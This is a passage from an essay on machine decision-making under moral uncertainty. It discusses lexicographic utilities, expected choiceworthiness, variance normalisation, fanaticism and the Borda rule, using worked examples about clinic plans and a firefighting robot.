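Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences violate continuity but satisfy the other axioms can still rank gambles by expected utility. Each utility is then an ordered list of numbers, or vector. The agent compares the first entries and looks at the second only if the first are equal.

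Shakerinava and colleagues work out the simplest case, with one infinitely bad outcome. This disaster has the utility (−1, 0), and every other outcome has a 0 followed by its ordinary utility. When the agent averages over a gamble, the first entry becomes minus the probability of disaster. A 1% chance of disaster gives −0.01 and a 99% chance gives −0.99, so the agent can distinguish the two gambles, which it couldn't do with an infinite penalty.

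The main alternative is a hard constraint. The program first discards every option whose risk exceeds a limit, then maximises the remaining score. With a limit of zero, it chooses the same option as it would with the ordered list whenever a completely safe option exists. If none exists, the constraint rules out everything, while the ordered list still selects the least risky option. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the methods on a route-planning problem. The agent cuts through part of the unsafe region under a penalty, but goes around it under the ordered list or the zero limit.

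A risk limit above zero can lead a program to choose between plans at random. Suppose the average risk must not exceed 1%, and the program has two plans, one with no risk and a total of 15, the other with a 2% risk and a total of 21. Tossing a coin between them gives an average risk of exactly 1% and an average total of 18, so a program that maximises the average total within the limit will toss the coin. A patient might reasonably object to being exposed to a gamble just because the limit allows it.

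A more serious drawback of the ordered list is that the first entry nearly always decides the choice. If two plans differ in risk by one in a billion, they aren't tied, so the program never compares them on wellbeing. For example, driving an ambulance carries a small risk of running someone over. A program that puts the risk of killing first, and doesn't count letting people die as killing, won't send the ambulance out. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that these lists suit only aims that cannot be traded off, and that such aims may be uncommon in practice.

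Researchers have nevertheless built learning systems that rank objectives in strict order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that maximise one reward and then, among all the ways of doing so, maximise the next. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports practical problems with earlier methods for ordered objectives, including agents that could not reach their goal.

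### The priority of liberty

An ordered list seems a natural way to represent Rawls's strict order of liberty, opportunity and the worst-off, but much depends on what the first entry measures. Whitfield's *The Priority of Liberty* quotes a definition from *A Theory of Justice* in which a principle comes into play only once the earlier ones are "either fully met or do not apply". On this definition, liberty is a standard that a society can meet, after which the later principles count.

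Rawls's original 1971 wording gave everyone an equal right to "the most extensive total system" of liberties. A program that applied this literally would choose any gain in liberty, however small, over any economic gain. Rawls (1981) replaced the phrase with "a fully adequate scheme" in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*. The newer version is much easier to code because the first entry can be a pass or a fail. Suppose again that plan B bars a religious minority from training as doctors. It fails one of the two earlier principles, so the program rejects it despite its high minimum. If A and C pass both, the program picks C, whose worst-off group is at 4, compared with 1 under A.

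Deciding what counts as a pass is the hard part. Basic liberties conflict with one another, and Rawls allows a society to limit one only for the sake of other basic liberties. He also distinguishes restricting a liberty from regulating it. Rules of order in a debate regulate speech, whereas a ban on arguing for a religious doctrine restricts it. Regulation is acceptable as long as it preserves what he calls the "central range of application" of each liberty. He wants a short list of basic liberties because a long one would bring back the balancing of claims that their priority was supposed to avoid.

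The priority of liberty also has an exception for societies that cannot yet secure the liberties. A program with an ordered list therefore relies on people to decide which liberties belong on it, what each one protects at its core, and whether the society is ready for the order to apply. Since the effects of policies are rarely certain, people would also have to decide how likely a policy must be to meet the liberty requirement, and Rawls gives no figure.

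### What a weight can mean

Even if every theory had perfect scores, a weight of 0.6 on utilitarianism could mean quite different things.

| Reading of the weight | What 0.6 means | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief | The designer thinks utilitarianism is somewhat more likely to be correct than not | Arguments about ethics |
| Share of a population | 60% of people hold utilitarian views | A new survey |
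| Reliability | Utilitarian verdicts deserve this much trust in this situation | Better forecasts or more computing time |

The degree of belief is the only one of these that expresses moral uncertainty as philosophers define it. Designers should still be careful with extreme values. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Unlike those people's answers, a designer's judgments about moral theories can't be checked, so there is little to correct overconfidence. Relying on designers' beliefs also gives a few people great influence over everyone the system affects, which helps explain the appeal of counting how many people support each theory.

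Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus took the second route in *Computer Says I Don't Know*. They used a latent class choice model, which estimates from people's choices between policies how much each class of moral preference values each effect of a policy and how large each class is. Those preferences provide the scores, and the class sizes provide the weights. To illustrate the approach, they compared two imagined AI systems making a society's policy choices, one with several classes and one that was morally certain, and highlighted cases in which the two chose different policies.

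This neatly solves the practical problem, since one set of data yields both inputs. But the disagreement between the systems shows only that the modelling choice matters, not that the uncertain system chose better. The classes are also patterns of choice rather than ethical theories, so a group that puts great weight on avoiding deaths might contain utilitarians, Kantians and people who have never thought about ethical theory. In models of this type, the size of a group's scores partly reflects how consistently its members choose, so a group that chooses consistently can look like one that thinks more is at stake.

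### Resembling a theory and believing it

Some systems produce numbers that closely resemble credences. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that reads a description of a moral dilemma and outputs a distribution over ethical theories. The broad categories are consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, each with five sub-theories, such as act utilitarianism, divine command theory and the ethics of care. The benchmark has 450 cases, 30 for each sub-theory, drawn mainly from first-person accounts on internet forums.

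The classifier picked the labelled sub-theory 88.89% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The test set was probably small, with only 90 cases, because every accuracy in the paper matches a multiple of 1/90. When the researchers removed the scores for the broad theories from the inputs, accuracy fell to 85.56%, a difference of three cases if the test set had 90.

The labels also depend heavily on one language model. DeepSeek V3 scored each case for its resemblance to the broad theories, and the researchers treated its scores as the true values because an expert found that this model agreed most closely with human annotators. When the forums supplied too few cases for a sub-theory, the researchers had DeepSeek write more from a prompt that explained the theory. The classifier may therefore have partly learned how DeepSeek writes about ethics.

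Even a perfect classifier of this kind wouldn't produce credences. Given an account of a nurse who keeps a promise to a dying patient at some cost to others, it should put most of its weight on deontology. A convinced utilitarian would label the story the same way, because recognising deontological reasoning doesn't require accepting it.

Aijaz and colleagues found the distributions too spread out, so they sharpened them with a "temperature" setting of 0.6. This cut the entropy, a measure of spread, from 1.66 to 0.61. If they used natural logarithms, this is like going from an even split among about five theories to an even split among about two. Sharpening can be a reasonable way to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy, but it involved no new argument about ethics, so it gives no reason to be more confident in any moral theory.

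The weights would look more like beliefs if they stayed the same across unrelated cases, helped determine what the system did, and changed in response to good arguments about the theories. The classifier's weights change with the subject of the story, as a description of the story should. Its makers don't claim that the weights are more than a description. They suggest, for instance, that the classifier could pass ambiguous cases to people, which seems sensible.

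### Weights that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil combine these readings of the weights in *Accounting for Context*. Each weight starts as the share of people who favour a theory, though according to a footnote it can instead be one person's confidence in that theory. The adjustment for context then takes reliability into account.

In one example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, the right room contains an unconscious patient, and the robot can deal with only one of the fires. Utilitarianism starts with a weight of 0.6 and deontology with 0.4. With little time or computing power, the robot predicts that the blockade will continue and calculates that saving the insulin will save more lives. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon.

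Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the left room. They give a reliability of 1 to deontology, which follows a simple rule about people in immediate danger. Multiplying the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4 by these reliabilities gives 0.06 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum to make the weights add up to 1 again gives about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. The weights for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because the robot knows well enough what happens if it saves the patient.

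They also offer a more cautious rule that uses the smaller of the original weight and the reliability. For the left room, this gives weights of 0.2 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for deontology. The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and the right room scores 0 and 3, so their weighted averages are 0.2 and 1.2. The robot therefore saves the patient. It would have done so without any adjustment, since the original weights give 0.6 and 1.2, so the example doesn't really show what the adjustment is for.

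A second example compares act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of every act, with two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates only where it doesn't. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient but not the insulin. The robot has even less computing power than in the first example, so every verdict that depends on calculation has a reliability of 0.1, while the rule has a reliability of 1.

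| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Score from act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Its adjusted weight | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Score from two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Its adjusted weight | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, yet the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that both of their adjustment rules can produce such reversals when the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness.

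They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher overall admission rate than women although, by their account, women had the higher rate in each department. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hard to get into. Similarly, the left room's average comes mostly from the theory with low scores, while the right room's comes mostly from the theory with high scores.

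The comparison with Berkeley admissions explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. The weights at Berkeley were facts about where people had applied, and anyone who wants to know whether the departments favoured men should look at the rates within departments, not the combined rate. If anything, the analogy supports following the theories where they agree.

The reversal also conflicts with one of the main reasons for taking moral uncertainty seriously. MacAskill and colleagues conclude from a case much like the steak and tofu example that a person should choose the meal that is better on one view and worse on neither. The case for the left room is even stronger, since it is better on both views.

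If the weights are credences, they shouldn't vary by action, because whether utilitarianism is correct doesn't depend on which door the robot goes through. Letting the weights vary also makes the decision depend on where each theory's scale has its zero. Suppose we add 1 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, making them 2 and 1. On an interval scale this is still the same theory, and the addition would make no difference if both rooms had the same weights. With the adjusted weights, however, the left room now wins by 2.80 to 2.74. Szabo and Modgil could reply that their scores have a meaningful zero, but they would need to say what it is, and the conflict with the unanimous ranking would remain.

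Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people reason by the adjustment rules or that agents should. They are right to worry that a machine might trust a hasty forecast just because most people like the theory that requires it. Rules can be unreliable too, and they give the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which an ambulance driver should ignore to collect an injured person.

But doubt about a forecast is doubt about facts, so it can go into the utilitarian score. Suppose the insulin would save 20 people if the blockade continues and nobody if it ends. The expected number of lives saved in the left room is then 20 times the probability that the blockade continues, so utilitarianism favours the patient only if that probability is below 5%. The credence in utilitarianism can stay at 0.6. A small robot may not be able to work out the probability during a fire, but its designers could measure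 in advance how often such forecasts come true. They could instead lower the weight on utilitarianism for both rooms at once. In the second example, the robot would then go left whatever the weights were, because both theories favour the left room.

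## Maximising expected choiceworthiness and the problem of scales

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as the default rule for combining theories. Under this rule, the program chooses the option with the highest p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ, where pᵢ is its credence in theory i and sᵢ is the option's score under that theory.

Suppose the health authority has a credence of p in utilitarianism and 1 − p in maximin. Its program uses total wellbeing as the utilitarian score and the lowest level of wellbeing as the maximin score.

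| Plan | Utilitarian score | Maximin score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 1 | 1 + 20p |
| B | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |
| C | 19 | 4 | 4 + 15p |

Plan A wins when p is above 0.6, plan B wins when p is below 0.2, and plan C wins in between.

### The analogy with factual uncertainty

Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when the facts are uncertain, takes the same kind of average over possible outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty should be handled the same way. People use the same decision theory whether they are unsure about biology or the weather, so switching to another for ethics would be arbitrary.

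We can assign probabilities to moral theories even if each theory is necessarily true or necessarily false, just as we can to mathematical claims. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit should pay up to ten cents for the bet, even though the digit could not have been different.

They also describe Sophie, who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she lacks facts about chickens' experiences or a moral view about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of effort classifying her doubt before deciding what to eat. Zanetti is not convinced, because someone torn between moral theories must know what those theories are, and so should be able to tell how much of her doubt is moral. That is true of an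 authority choosing between utilitarianism and maximin, but less obviously true of Sophie, since the idea of a person mixes facts with values.

Even if the analogy holds, it supports only using the same rule for moral and factual uncertainty. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes when the facts are uncertain. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if she is right, the same caution should apply to uncertainty about moral theories. The analogy also requires the theories' scores to share a scale, as the possible winnings in a bet do.

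### Following the theory one believes most

A simpler rule is to do whatever the most credible theory recommends. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of this rule, My Favourite Theory, in 2014. For the clinic plans, it selects A if p is above 0.5 and B if p is below 0.5, and it never selects C. The rule is attractive because it doesn't compare scores across theories and so needs no common scale.

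The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, discusses a case from Gustafsson and Torpman in which someone has a credence of 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in another. Under the more credible theory, option X is slightly nasty and option Y is merely okay. Under the other, X is saintly and Y is terrible. My Favourite Theory picks Y, though most people would want to avoid a 49% chance of doing something terrible. Gustafsson and Torpman answer that this intuition depends on comparing "slightly nasty" under one theory with "terrible" under another, and they think nobody can make that comparison. Van de Poel shares some of their scepticism but points out that the case needs only a modest comparison.

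A more damaging objection doesn't depend on comparing theories. Suppose the authority has a credence of 0.1 in utilitarianism and divides the remaining 0.9 equally between ten versions of alpha-fairness, with values of α from 1 to 5. Utilitarianism is now the favourite theory, so the authority picks plan A, although it is 90% sure that C is better. MacAskill and colleagues make this objection with a similar case, in which utilitarianism has a credence of 2% and 98 versions of prioritarianism have 1% each.

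Counting the ten versions as one theory would solve the problem, but Gustafsson and Torpman allow this only if the decision-maker is certain that the versions will never recommend different things. Versions with different values of α sometimes do. According to van de Poel, Gustafsson and Torpman think we should accept the result unless someone finds a better way to count theories. Gustafsson has since suggested grouping theories that share a scale and following the group with the highest total credence, but this doesn't help if the versions of prioritarianism have no common scale. Averaging avoids the problem, because dividing a credence of 0.9 among ten theories with the same scores leaves the sum unchanged.

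### The view that moral uncertainty makes no difference

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the whole project because they think what you ought to do depends on which moral theory is correct, not on how likely you think each one is. If maximin is correct, the authority ought to choose plan B, no matter how plausible it finds utilitarianism.

Harman argues that a false moral belief doesn't excuse a wrong act, because failing to see that an act is wrong is a way of caring too little about what makes it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is too harsh on someone who has studied the arguments as carefully as she can and still can't decide. Brian Hedden adds that moral truths, unlike some facts, are in principle open to anyone who thinks hard enough. Van de Poel answers that these truths may still be out of reach in practice, even for a serious person.

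In Weatherson's example about self-interest, Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it, but he gives a little credence to the view that seeing beautiful things is good for people anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a gallery visit takes time Bob could spend on something he enjoys. In a fairer version, Bob has two equally easy routes home, and only one passes great architecture. They think he should take that route. This is plausible, though Weatherson could still deny that taking the other route would be a mistake.

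He also raises a regress. If people can be uncertain about ethics, they can also be uncertain about how to act under that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people run out of levels of uncertainty quite soon, and that every theory of rational choice eventually relies on a rule that applies even to people who doubt it. In a program, the designers decide where the levels stop. For example, a program that averages the scores may represent uncertainty about utilitarianism while treating averaging as a fixed rule.

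Weatherson distrusts any argument that tells people to act on a view merely because it might be true. One such argument starts from Peter Singer's claim that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Giving is surely permissible, the argument goes, so anyone with the slightest credence in Singer's claim should give. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this does not follow, but they blame a careless use of the rule, because most people also have some credence in the view that they have more reason to spend the money on themselves and their families. If wrongly keeping the money would be ten times as serious as wrongly giving it away, the rule favours giving only when the credence in Singer's view is above about a tenth.

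A designer who agrees with Weatherson and Harman still has to choose what to program. Presumably she would program the theory she thinks is correct, which in practice means her favourite theory. She would then need an answer to the case of the ten alphas.

### The same theory in different units

The authority could just as well score the plans by their average wellbeing (7, 5 and 6.33). This changes nothing a utilitarian cares about, but it shifts the thresholds. Plan A now wins only when p is above about 0.82, and plan B wins whenever p is below about 0.43. At p = 0.7, plan A wins by 15 to 14.5 if the program uses totals, while plan C wins by 5.63 to 5.2 if it uses averages. With the authority's beliefs unchanged, the choice of units determines whether group 3 has a wellbeing of 1 or 4.

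The effect can be larger when there are more theories. Van de Poel gives made-up scores for a government deciding on a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Option | Utilitarian (credence 0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

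A full lockdown wins. But if the government doubles all the libertarian scores, "no lockdown" rises to 38 and wins easily, even though the government finds the libertarian theory the least credible. The doubling doesn't change that theory's ranking of the options or the relative gaps between them.

Van de Poel's main objection is that a government could not justify such a decision to its citizens. It could show them the calculation, but it couldn't explain how the reasons behind the different theories add up to a reason for a full lockdown. This goes too far as a general objection, because an authority that picks plan C can justify it by saying that C is nearly as good as the best plan under both theories and avoids a grave mistake under either. But the objection succeeds when the choice of units decides the outcome, because nobody could justify leaving group 3 at 1 by saying that the analysts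 happened to use totals.

### Can anyone compare stakes across theories?

If intertheoretic comparisons were possible, there would be a fact about which units are right, and the choice of units would not be arbitrary. An intertheoretic comparison is a judgement that one thing matters more according to one theory than another thing does according to a different theory.

The most general argument against comparing units between moral theories is that multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change the theory if its scores are on an interval scale. So if a moral theory is only a ranking of options and gambles, there is no fact about how its unit compares with another theory's.

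MacAskill and colleagues argue that a moral theory is more than a ranking of options. They imagine a woman who thinks that everyone's welfare matters, but that the welfare of her family and friends matters more because of her relationship to them. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might have decided that relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she stands in such a relationship to everyone, so strangers matter more than she thought. Both views rank every option identically, but more is at stake under the second, and it would make sense for her to be disappointed by the first and not by the second. Whether comparisons between theories are possible depends largely on whether these views are two moral theories or one theory with two rationales.

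People make such comparisons in ordinary life. We understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. People also often weigh a small risk of a grave wrong against a large risk of a trivial one, which would make no sense if, as a sceptic could say, Laura had only moved stealing down her ranking of acts. Comparisons are easiest when two views differ on a single issue. Susan's views about the drug differ only on whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts, so it is natural to give Anne's welfare the same score under both.

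Utilitarianism and maximin are harder to compare, even though they seem to have much in common. Suppose both theories agree on the value of raising group 3, the worst-off group, by one unit while it remains the worst off. This adds 1 to both the total and the lowest level, so the program should use totals. Suppose instead that they agree on the value of raising all three groups by one unit. This adds 1 to both the average and the lowest level, so the program should use averages. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they lead to different plans at p = 0.7.

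MacAskill and colleagues find the same difficulty with utilitarianism and a prioritarian theory that takes the square root of each person's years of life. Both theories agree that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, but this does not give them a common unit, because the exchange rate between their units depends on the patient's age. If a drug gives a 16-year-old nine more years, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If the patient is 64, the prioritarian gain is about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

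Another objection is that some natural comparisons between theories let one swamp the other. Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, so total happiness would double. If one unit of total happiness matters as much under total utilitarianism as one unit of average happiness does under average utilitarianism, anyone who isn't more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view should support the policy, a conclusion Hedden thinks is crazy.

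MacAskill and colleagues reply that swamping isn't evidence against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. This risk dominated any sensible calculation until physicists ruled it out, but that was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad than it seemed. The reply works when there are independent grounds for the comparison, but it doesn't help someone who has just assumed that the two units are equal.

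MacAskill and colleagues hold that choiceworthiness is a real quantity on a universal scale. As van de Poel says, the existence of such a scale would not settle which numbers to put in the table. MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing one's credence among versions of a theory that differ only in the size of the stakes they assign. The authority could split its 0.7 credence in utilitarianism equally between a version scored by totals and one scored by averages. Plan A then wins by 10.1 to 10.07. This makes the doubt explicit, but the version with the larger numbers has three times as much influence as the other, and the authority still needs some basis for the even split.

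### Giving theories equal variance

When theories can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation, which rescales the theories' scores to have equal variance so that no theory gains influence from its choice of units. The program subtracts a theory's mean score from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation. For the clinic plans, the utilitarian totals have a mean of 18.33 and a standard deviation of 2.49, while the maximin scores have a mean of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 1.70.

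| Plan | Utilitarian score, normalised | Maximin score, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.07 | −1.37 |
| B | −1.34 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Plan A wins when p is above about 0.69, and plan B wins when p is below about 0.27. Dividing all the scores by three also divides their standard deviation by three, so averages would produce the same table, and the method solves the problem of units.

A program could remove the units in other ways. Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the mean. MacAskill and colleagues answer that equalising variance is the best way to give theories an "equal say", so that only credence determines how much influence each one has.

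They illustrate the difference with a woman who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The best option under the utilitarian theory is saving 10 billion lives, and the worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If Lockhart's method covers every option she might ever face, it makes a lie as bad under absolutism as 10 billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so she must not lie. Equal variance greatly reduces the absolutist theory's influence. That theory gives nearly every option its top or bottom score, so its variance is large for its range, whereas utilitarian scores mostly cluster near the middle.

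There is also a geometric argument for equalising the variance. A theory's scores for the three clinic plans are the coordinates of a point in space. A theory that is indifferent between the plans gives them equal scores and has no effect on the choice. The utilitarian point (21, 15, 19) is 4.32 from the nearest point with three equal coordinates, and the maximin point (1, 5, 4) is 2.94 from its nearest such point. Because this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, equalising the variance places both theories equally far from indifference.

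Sepielli also points out that nobody can be unfair to a theory. If little is at stake under a theory, its scores should reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they use equal variance only for theories that can't be compared, so there is no fact about the relative stakes for the method to distort. But utilitarians can compare the stakes of two decisions without mentioning any other theory. Suppose the plans had totals of 18.02, 17.96 and 18.00 instead of 21, 15 and 19, with the same lowest levels as before. To a utilitarian, this choice matters a hundredth as much as the original one. The normalised scores are identical in both cases, so utilitarianism has as much influence over this choice as over the original.

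### An option nobody wants

Suppose an official adds plan D, which leaves every group at 0. Both theories rank D last, but adding it changes the result. The standard deviation of the utilitarian scores rises from 2.49 to 8.23, while that of the maximin scores rises only from 1.70 to 2.06. Dividing by these larger standard deviations shrinks utilitarianism's preference for A over C far more than it shrinks maximin's preference for C over A.

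| Scoring method | B wins below | A wins above | Choice at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals and lowest levels | 0.20 | 0.60 | A |
| Averages and lowest levels | 0.43 | 0.82 | C |
| Equal variance | 0.27 | 0.69 | A |
| Equal variance, with plan D on the list | 0.50 | 0.86 | C |

At p = 0.7, adding a plan that nobody would choose changes the choice from A to C. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that such an addition not affect the choice among the other plans.

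MacAskill and colleagues know that their method can do this. Calculating the variance over all conceivable options, instead of those on the list, would avoid it because plan D would already be included. They tentatively reject this because nobody could work out such a variance. They also argue that the violation is less worrying here than in elections, where it encourages voters to misstate their preferences, because theories can't vote tactically.

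However, the people who write the list of options can manipulate the result. An official who wanted plan C could get it by adding plan D, without anyone lying about any theory. For an automated system, this is probably a stronger objection than the one about tactical voting. Designers could instead calculate the variances once, from a fixed collection of typical decisions. Adding plan D would then not change the result, though it would still depend on which decisions were in the collection.

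Duplicate options cause a similar problem. If someone lists plan B twice under different names, the threshold for A rises from 0.69 to just over 0.70, which changes the choice at p = 0.7 to C. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a weight and making duplicates share a single weight. Weights don't solve the problem of plan D, because D is a distinct option. Even if D had only 0.3% of the total weight and the other plans shared the rest equally, the choice at p = 0.7 would still be C.

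### Fanaticism

Fanaticism can arise even without infinite penalties, because a theory with a tiny credence can determine the decision if its stakes are large enough. In Zanetti's example, an agent has a credence of 0.495 in each of two theories, both of which score option X at 0 and option Z at 100. Her remaining credence of 0.01 is in a third theory, which scores X at 9,999 and Z at 0. The expected choiceworthiness of X is 99.99 and that of Z is 99, so she should choose X, although she is 99% sure that it is worthless.

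Infinite scores make the problem worse. If an absolutist theory gives lying a score of minus infinity, the rule forbids an agent with any credence in that theory from lying to save ten lives. But the agent should also have some credence in a theory under which failing to save them is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected score of minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that expected utility theory has the same problem with factual uncertainty, such as a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven. They expect any solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, but admit that no wholly satisfactory one exists. A designer still has to act, and each available remedy has drawbacks.

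One response is to bound the scores. With a cap of 1,000, option X in Zanetti's example averages only 10, and Z wins. But if the third theory counts lives saved, the program now treats saving 1,000 people and saving 9,999 as equally good. A curve that levels off gradually avoids such exact ties, but the value of saving one more life may then depend on how much good has already happened, even in the distant past.

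Normalisation also works in this example. If the third option scores 0 under every theory, equal variance makes the gap between X and Z the same size under all three theories, so X wins only if the credence in the third theory is above 0.5. The drawback is that the program ignores high stakes even when they are real. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. The options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. The versions agree about humans, so it is natural to score the worlds at 0, 100 and 100 under the first and 0, 100 and 500 under the second. Lockhart's method shrinks the second set to 0, 20 and 100, so someone who starts to care about animals would have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as before.

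Normalisation doesn't help with infinite scores, because they have no usable variance. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating absolutism as a bare ranking in these cases and using a voting rule. Alternatively, the agent could use ordered lists of scores and divide her credence in utilitarianism between two versions. In the first, saving lives only breaks ties left by the absolutist's ban on lying, while in the second, lying is as bad as absolutists think but saving ten lives matters far more. In their table, lying to save ten people scores −1 under absolutism and 99 under the second version, so she should lie if her credence in that version is more than 1/99 of her credence in absolutism. This gives the right answer only by setting one unlikely view with enormous stakes against another.

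The simplest remedy is to discard theories with tiny credences. Jacob Ross suggested that a rational person would give fanatical theories a credence of zero, or one smaller than any ordinary positive number. MacAskill and colleagues think this is overconfident, since Kant seems to have held such a theory and a credence of zero means that no argument could change one's mind. A designer could instead discard every theory below some limit, say 2%, but that brings back the problem of counting theories. If an authority divided a credence of 98% equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism, the program would discard them all and follow the one remaining theory, which has a credence of only 2%.

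Zanetti suggests treating the choice of scale as a further uncertainty, much as scientists treat a choice between models. A cautious agent would try several scales and pick an option that does reasonably well on all of them. In his example, the agent would reject X, which wins on the raw scores but does badly after normalisation. At p = 0.7, an authority using this approach would probably pick plan C, which wins on two of the four scales in the table above and comes a close second on the others. On totals, C trails A by 0.5, while B trails A by 3. The authority would still have to decide which scales to try and how close a second place must be to count as doing reasonably well.

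## Voting, bargaining and moral parliaments

A program needs a common unit for different moral theories only if it adds their scores together. Voting methods instead count ranks or votes, and bargaining methods multiply the theories' gains.

### The Borda rule

For theories that only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule. An option's score under a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. The program multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total.

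Utilitarianism ranks the clinic plans A, C, B, so it gives them 2, 0 and −2 points. Maximin ranks them B, C, A. With a credence of p in utilitarianism, A scores 4p − 2, C scores 0 and B scores 2 − 4p. All three plans tie at p = 0.5, and A wins at p = 0.7.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that breaking the tie in favor of C because neither theory ranks it last would be a kind of risk aversion, and that an agent who is risk-neutral when averaging scores should be risk-neutral here too. But averaging the totals and lowest levels at p = 0.5 selects C without any risk aversion, because C is a close second under both theories, and ranks don't show how close the options are.

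The Borda rule looks better when there are more theories. In another example, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. Ordering a retrial would make a riot much less likely.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | retrial, acquit, convict |
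| Deontology | 0.31 | acquit, retrial, convict |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict, although she is 65% sure that conviction is the worst option. The Borda rule selects a retrial, which scores 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.6 for conviction.

Many voting theorists prefer rules that elect any option able to beat each of the others head to head. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules because, unlike the Borda rule, they can switch to an option that a theory ranks lower when credence in that theory rises. In their example, a military commander has four options and divides her credence among five moral theories, and one such rule selects option D. When her credence in the fifth theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the rule switches to option B, which the fifth theory ranks below D.

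The Borda rule is sensitive to how the options are listed, however. Suppose a bystander can stop a runaway train by flicking a switch, which kills one person, or by pushing a large man in front of it. She can also do nothing and let five people die. Given her credences in utilitarianism and two Kantian theories, flicking the switch wins with a score of 0.5, against 0.4 for doing nothing. If flicking the switch left and flicking it right count as separate options, doing nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.5. Making duplicate options share a single weight solves this.

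It doesn't solve the problem of distinct but useless options. Suppose an official adds two clinic plans, (5, 5, 3) and (5, 4, 2), that are worse than C for every group. Utilitarianism ranks both below A, B and C, but maximin ranks them between C and A, which widens the gap between C and A under maximin only. At p = 0.7, C now scores 2 and A scores 1.6, so C wins. (Plan D, which serves nobody, has no such effect, because both theories rank it last and it adds one point to every other plan.)

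A program could first remove any option that another option beats under every theory. But if there are only two theories and neither has ties, the two theories rank the remaining options in opposite orders. The Borda rule then always chooses the top option of the theory with the higher credence, as My Favourite Theory does.

### What Arrow's theorem proves

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

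- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.
- No voter's ranking always prevails over everyone else's.

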